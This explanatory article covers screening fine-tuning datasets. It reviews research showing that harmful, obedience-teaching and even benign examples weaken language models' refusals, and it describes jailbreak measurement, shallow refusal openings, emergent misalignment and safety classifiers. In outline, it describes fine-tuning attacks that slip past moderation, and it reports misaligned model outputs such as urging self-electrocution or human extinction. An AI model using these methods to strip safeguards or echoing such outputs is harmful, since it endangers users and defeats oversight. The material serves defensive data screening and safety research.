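# Screening fine-tuning datasets for harmful content and obedience bias before training

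## What is fine-tuning data, and why screen it?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as answering a shop's customers or summarising medical notes. Each fine-tuning example in the dataset pairs a prompt with the response the developer wants the model to give. Screening means scoring or reviewing these examples before training starts, to find any that should be removed, rewritten or passed to a person for a decision. The aim is to preserve behaviour the model already had, above all its refusal of harmful requests.

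### From raw text to a customised model

A language model begins with pretraining. The developer runs a very large collection of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. The resulting model is not yet a good assistant. It may continue a question with more questions, and it has no particular tendency to refuse a request for malware. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) describes the two methods developers most often use to fix this. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the model for the kinds of responses people prefer. Refusals come largely from these two methods, and providers usually apply them before release, as *From Parameter Dynamics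 to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes.

Fine-tuning by a customer comes afterwards. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered or had announced such customisation. The customer of a closed model uploads a file of examples, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result without seeing the parameters.

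Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that safety training set. Qi and colleagues found that a handful of harmful examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat, two widely used models of 2023, answer many other kinds of harmful requests, including bomb-making and malware requests that were not in the training examples. Stanford HAI takes this to mean that the training removed the guardrails over bad behaviour that was already there rather than adding new bad behaviour, which would explain why a small dataset can have a broad effect.

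A safety test after training can reveal the damage, but by then the customer has paid for the training run and still does not know which examples caused the damage. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) therefore treats preserving safety as a data selection problem, in which the goal is to find and remove those examples before training.

### What a model learns from one example

An invented shop, Larkfield Kitchenware, wants an assistant for its customers. In the format of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Qi and colleagues also used, a training example has three fields. The system field holds standing instructions: "You are the support assistant for Larkfield Kitchenware. Be brief and follow store policy." The user field holds the customer's message: "My kettle arrived yesterday with a cracked lid. Can I get a new one?" The assistant field holds the response for the model to imitate: "Yes, of course,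 and I'm sorry about the lid. We replace damaged items free of charge within 30 days of delivery. Please send me your order number and a photo of the crack."

Training makes that response more probable whenever the model meets that prompt. For a dataset of *m* examples with system prompts *s*, user messages *u* and responses *a*, the procedure looks for the change Δθ to the parameters θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

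$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Each term is the loss on one example, which is large when the model gives the desired response a low probability. The formula doesn't separate the parts of the response that the shop cares about from the rest. Training on the kettle example makes the 30-day policy, the apology, and the request for a photo more likely, as well as the opening "Yes, of course". One example changes the model very little, but if a thousand examples on different subjects all open by granting what the customer wants, granting requests is the most consistent pattern in the dataset.

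### Three targets of screening

An openly harmful example contains prohibited or dangerous content in its text. A mild case is a prompt that asks for a cruel message about a classmate's stammer, paired with a response that provides one. A human reviewer can recognise the harm from the words alone, and in principle a safety classifier (a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe) can too.

A dataset has obedience bias if it tends to show the assistant complying or agreeing when a good assistant would refuse, correct the user or ask a question. Suppose a Larkfield customer plans to run a kettle's cord under the hallway rug and asks which colour would show least, and the response recommends grey without mentioning the risk of fire. A reviewer with hundreds of examples to read might well let that pass. If the dataset has a thousand replies like this and none in which the assistant corrects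 a customer, the problem is the overall pattern, which reviewers won't find by reading one reply at a time.

Other examples look harmless but still weaken refusals. A request for five things to pack for a weekend by the sea, answered with a bulleted list, could be one of them. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) found that lists and mathematics were prominent among the harmless examples that did the most damage in its tests. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that ordinary toxicity filters miss such examples. To find them, a screener needs measurements from the model as well as the text.

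The categories overlap. A safety-degrading example is any example that weakens a model's refusals when the model trains on it, whatever its text looks like. Openly harmful examples usually have this effect, and obedient ones may. Qi and colleagues similarly divided datasets into explicitly harmful ones, implicitly harmful ones that teach the model to put obedience first, and ordinary benign ones. They wrote their obedience examples as a deliberate attack that would get past moderation, but obedience bias can also arise by accident, for instance when a shop builds its dataset from the conversations that customers rated highest.

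### Gradients, activations and directions

Research on screening often refers to gradients. A gradient is the direction and size of the change that training on an example would make to the model's parameters. In a model with only two parameters, for example, training on a known harmful response might raise the first by 3 and lower the second by 1, while training on a packing list might raise the first by 2 and lower the second by 1. The two texts would change the model in almost the same direction, even though their content is unrelated. Multiplying the changes parameter by parameter and adding the products gives a measure of this similarity: 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 7. An example that would lower the first parameter by 2 and raise the second by 1 gives −7 because it pushes the model the opposite way. He and colleagues use this kind of comparison because, for a small training step, a positive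 result means that training on one example also makes the other response more probable. This approximation becomes less reliable as training moves the parameters further from where they started.

A model processes text in successive stages called layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer while it reads or writes text. Activations differ with every text, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed while it runs. Anyone with a copy of the model can obtain activations by running an example through it.

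A direction is a line in activation space along which a trait can be measured. To find one for compliance, Zhang and colleagues take harmful prompts, each paired with a compliant response and a refusal. They average the activations for the compliant responses and subtract the average for the refusals. The result points from refusal toward compliance, and a new example's position along it can serve as a score.

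Both kinds of comparison need a reference set, a small collection of known harmful and safe responses to compare new examples with. The choice of reference set affects every score.

### Attack success rate

Most experiments on refusals report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing, so lower is safer. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques designed to get past a model's refusals, but tests of fine-tuned models often use only plain harmful requests.

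Qi and colleagues assembled 330 such requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. They collected one answer to each request and gave GPT-4 the answer, the request, the policy and a scoring guide. GPT-4 rated the harm of each answer from 1 to 5. Their version of the measure, the harmfulness rate, was the share of answers rated 5.

The way answers are judged can greatly change the measured attack success rate. He et al. fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 selected examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and then gave them 520 harmful requests. The attack success rate averaged 71.0% when GPT-3.5 graded the answers and 94.6% when every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. With 100 randomly chosen examples, the rates were 13.0% and 18.7%, so the large gap between selected and random data appears under either judge. Small gaps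 are less reliable, since a second way of selecting examples scored slightly below the first with GPT-3.5 as judge and slightly above it when judged by refusal phrases.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a far wider spread for a jailbreak that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by keyword matching and 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing each answer was. Of 50 final answers the researchers read from one of the models, 31 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

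A judge can also distort a comparison between two models that are equally safe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected rate as

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of those that the judge catches, and FPR the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. In their illustration two systems each give harmful answers half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Because its errors fall differently, the expected rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues confine their analysis to attacks through prompts, but the arithmetic holds for any set of judged answers. It matters for fine-tuning, which often changes the length and style of a model's answers, and so perhaps the judge's errors,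 between the test before training and the test after it.

The test requests need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one published set whose "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under political activities, they judged that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, so a model that answers the other nine may be behaving properly.

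The number of attempts also matters. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 1% of the time, it will almost always refuse a single attempt, but 90 independent attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Nguyen et al. saw a similar pattern in Llama 2, which refused all 50 of their plain requests when they tried each one once. When they tried each one 100 times, the language-model judge counted at least one success for half of the requests, although some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. Qi et al. and He et al. both set their models to give the most probable answer each time, which makes results easier to reproduce but misses rare failures.

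Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate would not measure whether a model refuses harmless requests or flatters its users. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that too many safety examples in the training data can make a model reject harmless queries. The test also consists only of harmful requests, so fine-tuning could teach a model to go along with customers' mistaken beliefs and bad plans without affecting its score.

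### Who can screen, and at what stage

The company that runs a fine-tuning service is in the best technical position to screen datasets. It receives every uploaded dataset and holds the model, so it can read the text and compute gradients and activations. But it usually lacks context, and may not know, for example, whether a file of blunt medical answers is meant for patients or surgeons.

The customer knows what the assistant is for and can judge whether it should have refused a particular request. But the customer of a closed model cannot see its parameters, so they must rely on the text or on scores from another model. Those scores may still be useful, because He and colleagues found that examples selected with one model also weakened the refusals of others.

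A dataset's publisher can screen it once for everyone who downloads it, but without knowing which models they will train or what other data they will add. This screening matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how users can run and alter such models on their own hardware, where no company oversees them. Careful users can still screen the data themselves, but those who want to remove a model's refusals will not.

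Screening a fine-tuning dataset leaves the model's existing knowledge in place and protects its tendency to withhold dangerous information. Filtering pretraining text, by contrast, tries to stop a model from acquiring that information. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining text. On a test of harmful capabilities, accuracy above random guessing was 33% lower than the baseline model's.

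Fine-tuning data still needs screening even when the pretraining data has been filtered. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) presents pretraining filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight language models. In biological models, however, the protection may not last. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned filtered models on the excluded viral proteins and restored the performance that filtering had removed. This cost about 80 dollars in computing time even for the largest model.

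## Which training examples weaken a model's refusals?

Openly harmful examples, examples that teach obedience, and ordinary examples can all weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023, and much of the later research on screening builds on their experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7B-Chat with its official fine-tuning recipe. Before and after training, they measured each model's harmfulness rate, which is the share of test requests whose answers GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

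### The 2023 experiments

The researchers drew the openly harmful data, in sets of 10, 50 or 100 examples, from conversations that Anthropic had collected to probe models for harmful behaviour. None of the examples overlapped with the test requests. Training made five passes through the examples. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than 20 cents and raised its share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. With ten examples, Llama 2 reached 50.0% after five parameter updates. Using 100 examples brought Llama 2 to 80.0% but added only three percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

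The obedience data consisted of ten handwritten conversations. They gave the assistant a new identity whose first duty was to follow instructions, and some showed it carrying out harmless requests. OpenAI's moderation tool and the GPT-4 judge flagged none of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 7.3% of the test requests after three passes through the data, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. The researchers kept the identity instructions in place during the test, so these figures don't measure how the model behaves without them. However, the instructions alone did not cause the harmful answers, since neither model gave any answers with the highest harmfulness rating under them before training.

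For ordinary data, Qi and colleagues used Alpaca and Dolly, two public instruction datasets, and trained for one epoch on each. They also trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
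| 10 obedient-identity examples, ten passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Ordinary data weakened refusals much less than the other two kinds. After training on it, models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with those in other categories. Larger training updates and smaller batches of examples generally weakened Llama 2's refusals further.

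These figures describe two models from 2023 and the checks that OpenAI ran on uploaded data at the time. The researchers reported their results to OpenAI before publishing them. The figures can't be used to predict what ten examples would do to a current commercial model.

### Ordinary data and newer models

Ordinary data still weakens refusals in newer open models. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning makes models more harmful while barely reducing their ability. This held both when training changed all the parameters and with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added ones. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on random samples of Alpaca and Dolly left the safeguards of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 prone to failure.

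How much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends on the dataset. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, trained Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 on medical answers, Python code, science problems and questions about Singapore's culture. They tested each model with 5,000 plain harmful questions and 5,000 that carried a jailbreak. The medical data raised Llama 3's attack success rate from 4.4% to 15.3% on plain questions and from 36.7% to 95.8% on jailbreak questions. The Singapore data slightly lowered both rates. The Python data left the rate on plain questions almost unchanged, at 4.3%, but doubled the rate on jailbreak questions to 73.4%, so a developer who tested only with plain questions would have missed the increase.

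Training on the same data can weaken one model's refusals much more than another's, even when both models had similarly low attack success rates beforehand. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on SAMSum, a dataset of summarised chats. Llama 2's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's rose from 1.8% to 2.0%.

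The effect also varies with the language of the training examples. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, used Gemini to write 1,000 harmless English examples and translate them into eight other languages. They trained six small models on each version and tested them with 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. The table gives the share of English requests that the three smallest models complied with.

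| Model | Before training | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Gemma's compliance more than doubled in every column. Qwen's fell, but training may simply have damaged the model, since it also complied with fewer harmless requests. English training hardly changed how the larger Gemma-3-4B responded to English requests, but training on the Portuguese version of the data made it comply with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese, which an English-only test would have missed.

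Some of these increases reflect aggressive training settings. With milder settings, training on English data raised Gemma-3-1B's rate from 30.2% to 44.1%. In their main experiments, Hawkins and colleagues tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters, and found smaller changes in the larger models.

The standard datasets may also not be entirely harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing benign datasets did comparatively modest damage in its tests, and that content moderation flagged examples in some of them. A few overlooked harmful examples could therefore explain part of the damage that researchers have attributed to ordinary data. They can't explain all of it, since Hawkins and colleagues inspected their examples by hand to exclude anything related to safety and still saw large increases. Within an ordinary dataset, a small share of innocent-looking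 examples can cause much of the damage, and gradient methods try to find them.

### The first words of a refusal

One explanation for this fragility lies in how refusals begin. A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of these first few tokens. They write the probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* as a product:

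$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\cdot p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here *h*₁ is the first token of the harmful answer and *h*₍>₁₎ is everything after it. Safety training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. A model trained this way refuses reliably as long as it starts with a refusal, but if its answer begins with "Sure", little prevents it from continuing with the harmful answer.

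Qi and colleagues tested how the opening words of an answer affect whether a model refuses. A version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%. When they gave the safety-trained version the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful text in 51.5% of cases.

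If safety depends so heavily on the opening of a reply, fine-tuning needs to change little to weaken it. The researchers trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples and found that the probabilities of the first tokens changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Harmless data may also change the first tokens, but more slowly. Training on many replies that open like the kettle reply's "Yes, of course" could make the model less likely to begin any answer with a refusal.

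To test whether the opening really causes the damage, Qi and colleagues changed the training method so that it held the first five tokens close to the original model. In effect, they multiplied the training signal for token *t* by a weight, which can be written as

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

where *r* is the probability that the model now gives the token, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The constant β sets how strongly the method resists change. At the start of training *r* is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. By the time training has doubled a token's probability, the weight is down to 0.4 where β is 2, but is still 0.97 where β is 0.1. The model can therefore learn new content while its openings stay nearly fixed.

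With this restriction, the attack success rate for Llama 2 after training on harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under standard training. The rate was 8.1% instead of 79.5% for the obedient-identity examples, and 3.2% instead of 23.4% for the chat summaries. Summary quality barely fell, but accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was about four points lower than with standard training.

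This is good evidence that changes to the opening cause most of the damage in Llama 2, and the results for Gemma on harmful and obedient data were similar. It doesn't explain why the chat summaries weakened Llama 2 but barely affected Gemma. Gemma's refusals are just as formulaic, with 96.7% of its answers to the harmful requests beginning "I am unable".

### Roles, disclaimers and layout

Wording that has little to do with a dataset's subject can also affect refusals. The medical dataset that Li and colleagues used tells the model to act as a medical professional. When they trained Llama 3 on the same questions and answers without that instruction, the attack success rate on jailbreak questions fell from 95.8% to 77.3%, possibly because a new role makes the model depart from the identity under which it learned to refuse.

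Training answers that mention being an AI seem to help preserve a model's refusals. GPT-4 wrote the answers in the Singapore dataset, and thousands of them contain a phrase such as "as an AI", often to warn that the information may be out of date. Li and colleagues rewrote these answers in the layout of the medical data, then made a second copy without the phrases. Llama 3 answered 3.1% of plain harmful questions after training on the copy with the phrases and 39.3% after training on the copy without them. For Qwen2, removing the phrases raised the rate only from 4.3% to 5.8%.

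Li and colleagues conclude that the phrases strengthen the model's sense of being a language model. But the phrases tend to occur where the assistant admits it can't fully provide what the user wants, so deleting them may have removed many of the dataset's examples of an assistant acknowledging a limit. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The researchers also told the model, in the copy without disclaimers, that it was a tourist guide in Singapore. This raised Llama 3's rate on plain questions from 39.3% to 64.2% and lowered Mistral's from 38.0% to 32.8%. Role-play instructions are worth checking, but removing every example that contains one could make some models less safe.

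The evidence on layout is mixed. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite answers as clearly itemised text, which usually reduced the damage. For Llama 3 trained on Python code, it cut the rate on jailbreak questions from 73.4% to 36.7%. But He and colleagues found lists among the most damaging harmless examples for Llama 2. The difference may come from the models or from the rewriting, since the safety-trained model that did it could have changed more than the layout. Either way, containing a list is a poor reason to delete an example.

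### Practice in compliance

Training a model to answer questions it used to refuse might teach it to refuse less in general. There can be legitimate reasons to train a model this way. For example, if a model wrongly refused to tell a Larkfield customer how to sharpen a boning knife, the shop might add a few correct answers to such questions to its training data.

Wang and colleagues trained models on harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse, each paired with a harmless answer. This made the models comply with harmful requests, but only if they had often refused the prompts before training and the prompts shared no simple surface feature that would let the models learn a narrow exception.

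Two datasets with the same answers show why the second condition matters. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 94% of the prompts in the first dataset and 91% in the second. The first dataset let the model learn a narrow exception, and after training on it the model answered 5% of harmful test requests without a refusal phrase. The second did not, and after training on it the model answered 69% without one. Wang and colleagues trained only once on each dataset, so small differences in their results mean little, but this difference is 64 percentage points. By this account, the shop's knife answers would do little harm if the model learned only that questions about kitchen knives are fine.

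This explanation fits everyday datasets less well. A model does not normally refuse to list what to pack for a weekend by the sea, so training on such a list does not replace a refusal. Zhang and colleagues still link the damage from such data to a shift toward compliance, which they measure in the model's activations.

Measurements by Hawkins and colleagues count against forgetting as a complete explanation for weakened refusals, though they cover only nine training languages and one depth in each model. Qi and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that a model might forget its safety training as it learns something new. In the simplest version of that idea, refusals suffer more when training changes the model more internally. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far training moved the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in each model's activations. English data moved it furthest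 in five of the six models, yet often changed compliance the least. In both Llama models, the smallest movements went with the largest increases in compliance.

### Emergent misalignment

Some narrow datasets cause a wider problem than weakened refusals. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to behave badly at one task also behaves badly on unrelated ones, even when nobody asks for anything harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code.

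Their dataset pairs requests for programming help, none of which explicitly ask for insecure code, with answers that contain security flaws. For example, an answer might set a file's permissions so that anyone using the computer can alter it. *Follow the Gradient*, which reuses the data, reports 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The trained model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) list some of these answers in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, including ones in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity.

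Betley and colleagues used two controls. Models trained on the secure code did not develop the behaviour, so programming data alone does not cause it. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a benign educational purpose did not develop it either. The second result is more informative because the answers still contained flawed code. The behaviour seems to depend on the conduct that the examples imply, in which the assistant gives a harmful answer to someone who asked for ordinary help.

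Researchers disagree about why such narrow data has so broad an effect. Some think training strengthens a "misaligned persona" already present in the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training, and compares versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to investigate this. Researchers who favor the erosion theory have to explain why an educational purpose in the prompt prevents the broad effect. Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each theory comes from different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test the theories against one another.

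Their own study puts eight open models and 13 datasets through the same procedure. It covers eight kinds of misbehaviour, among them deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and leaves out test items on the subject of the training data. If *r* is the rate of a misbehaviour before training and *r*′ the rate afterwards, the score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A model that deceived in 60% of its answers before training and 77% afterwards would score 0.425, because its deception rate rose by 17 of a possible 40 percentage points.

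Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, scores range from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect mistakes. LoRA may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because it left much of the model's unusual architecture untouched. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset.

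Training changed refusal rates little in these experiments, by an average of at most 6.3 percentage points for any model. Gemma-3-12B refused slightly more often after training, although its misbehaviour score was 0.220. A model could therefore become deceptive or abusive and still have a low attack success rate.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and found almost no increase in misbehaviour over the original models. Screening only the prompts will therefore miss this kind of harm. Screening for prohibited subjects may miss it too, because the harmful datasets included incorrect financial advice, false statements and sycophantic answers. The sycophantic answers are especially relevant to obedience bias, since models trained on them had an average score of 0.33 across other kinds of misbehaviour.

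Training on insecure code had surprisingly little effect here. The average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues originally used. Discrimination still increased on the broader test, with a score of 0.18. A developer who repeated only the original questions would have missed this increase.

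## How is openly harmful content found?

A screener can look for openly harmful examples in the text alone, without gradients or activations. A typical content screen removes broken and repeated examples, scores each remaining prompt together with its response, and sends uncertain cases to a person.

### From raw file to decision

Suppose Larkfield Kitchenware has collected 10,000 support conversations. The first check covers format. Every example needs a user message and an assistant response in the correct fields, because swapping them would train the assistant to write like a customer, including the angry ones. The check also catches empty and cut-off responses.

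The next step is to remove duplicates. Every copy of an example adds its own term to the training loss, so a bad reply that occurs 50 times has far more influence than one that occurs once. Comparing texts directly finds exact copies, but a similarity score is needed to find near copies, which may differ only in an order number. It helps to record each reply's count before deleting the copies, because a careless template that staff pasted into 50 conversations may have variants elsewhere in the data.

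A safety classifier then scores what remains. If the classifier cuts off long inputs, text past the cutoff could enter training unchecked, so long conversations need to be scored in overlapping parts. *CourtGuard* (2026), which studies how models apply written safety policies, describes a set-up that cut each input at 2,048 tokens.

The shop also has to decide how much risk to accept in each harm category. Qwen3Guard, a family of open safety classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, sorts unsafe text into categories such as violence, self-harm, personal information and copyright. It also rates each text as safe, controversial or unsafe, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Text is "controversial" if its harm depends on the context or on the developer's policy, and it counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. Larkfield might be strict about personal information,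 since support conversations contain many names and addresses, and loose about violence, since harmless questions about knives would otherwise be flagged.

Numerical thresholds allow finer control, but the scores need checking. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 safety classifiers and commercial moderation services by their verdicts alone. Many of the commercial services give no confidence scores, and the researchers saw no clear evidence that the probabilities from models such as Meta's Llama Guard match the true chance of harm. A shop that wants thresholds should therefore label a few hundred of its own examples, set the thresholds on some of them, and test on others that resemble real customer questions. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tests filters based on a model's activations, a low false-alarm rate on one benchmark did not carry over to legitimate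 requests on the same topics as harmful ones.

Reviewers should spend their time on the uncertain cases. The Qwen team trained one model inclined to flag text and another inclined to pass it, then labeled text "controversial" where the two disagreed. A screener can similarly run two different classifiers and send the examples they disagree on to a person. Examples that include long documents also deserve attention. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) reports that adding retrieved documents to safe queries changed classifiers' verdicts in about 14% of cases. Harmless Wikipedia text tended to push verdicts toward "safe", which reduces false alarms but can also cause classifiers to miss a harmful request.

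For each of these cases, the reviewer decides whether to remove, rewrite or keep the example. Removal suits an example with no legitimate purpose. Rewriting keeps the prompt and replaces the response with a refusal or a safe answer, so the example teaches the behaviour the shop wants. The new version should be screened again, since the rewrite may have introduced a different problem.

### Why the prompt and response belong together

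A classifier needs both the prompt and the response to judge whether a training example is harmful. Suppose a customer asks which cleaning products to mix to make a poisonous gas, and the assistant refuses. A classifier that saw only the prompt would rank this example among the most dangerous in the file, even though it is among the most useful for training because it makes the model more likely to refuse such requests. A classifier that saw only the response could miss harmful examples, since "Two spoonfuls, and he won't taste it" could be about sweetener or sleeping pills.

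| Prompt | Response | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | Keep |
| Harmful | Complies | Remove, or replace the response |
| Harmless | Harmful | Remove, or correct the response |
| Harmless | Refuses | Review, since it may teach needless refusal |

Qwen3Guard labels the safety of the prompt and the response separately, and also labels whether the response is a refusal. The refusal label alone isn't enough to show that a response is safe. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, the version with 4 billion parameters found 98.4% of the refusals, but about one in six of the responses it labelled as refusals was not a refusal. A response that apologises and then helps might be mislabelled this way, so the response still needs its own safety label.

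Context also seems to improve accuracy. Kang and colleagues compared how classifiers performed on conversations and on single statements and requests, excluding five classifiers that performed too poorly to be informative. Of the remaining 14 classifiers, 13 did better on conversations about cybersecurity and 12 did better on conversations about code.

Even a judge model given both the prompt and the response can discard refusals if its criteria don't cover them. *Follow the Gradient* used Qwen3-8B to grade all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), then removed the worst-scoring 20%. This removed 44.3% of WildGuardMix and 32.8% of WildJailbreak, two parts of the dataset meant to teach safe behaviour. The criteria assigned a score of 3 to a brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crime, and lacked the exception for refusals that criteria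 for fine-tuning data need.

### Word lists, classifiers and judges

Screening with a word list takes fewer resources than any other method. The list flags every example that contains a listed term, and it works well for slurs or text in the format of a card number. But it ignores meaning, so it can flag harmless text. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill", which can refer to ending a computer process. A list would also miss the sleeping-pill reply, which contains no word that a list would include.

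A safety classifier can learn from examples to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones with similar wording. The Qwen team paired unsafe prompts with similarly worded safe ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that its classifier would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, a classifier named Arbiter wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in safe contexts.

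Most evaluations summarise a classifier by its F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of flags that are right, with recall *R*, the share of harmful examples that the classifier catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

In the Qwen team's own tests on English responses, the largest Qwen3Guard averaged 83.9 out of 100, compared with 79.9 for the Allen Institute's WildGuard and 67.5 for Llama Guard 4. The comparison favours Qwen3Guard somewhat, because its average uses either its strict or its loose mode, whichever did better on each test set. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts with permissive labels, the loose mode scored 82.8 and the strict mode 68.9. On Aegis, whose labels are stricter, the loose mode scored 76.0 and the strict mode 91.4. Much of a classifier's apparent error therefore comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful.

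Newer classifiers have not changed the ranking much. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a mean F1 score of 84.91 for its largest model and about 84.5 for Qwen3Guard. That gap is too small to be a good basis for choosing between them, and testing both on a few hundred labelled examples from the shop's own data would be more informative.

A language-model judge applies a written policy, so a developer can change the policy without training a new classifier. *CourtGuard* describes the format for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open model for this task. The policy goes in one message and the prompt and response in another, and the model outputs its reasoning and then a verdict. Larkfield could add a rule against replies that recommend unsafe uses of an appliance, which a classifier's standard categories probably wouldn't cover.

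Judges also make mistakes. In *GSPR* (2025), researchers read 80 wrong verdicts from a judge that reasons about policies. The judge had misread or overextended the policy in 20 cases and been too cautious in 17. In 10, its final answer contradicted its reasoning. *AdaGuard* (2026) addresses some of these errors by requiring separate reasoning for every policy and rejecting any reasoning that uses outside criteria or the model's own default rules. Reviewers can check written reasoning, but producing it makes a judge slower and more expensive than a classifier, so it makes sense to run the classifier on everything and the judge only on what the classifier flags.

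The criteria also have to suit the task. The scale in *Follow the Gradient* measures whether text is appropriate for a general audience, so a casual reference to alcohol scores 1 point and mild medical advice without a disclaimer scores 2. By that standard, Larkfield's replies about wine glasses would count as slightly unsafe.

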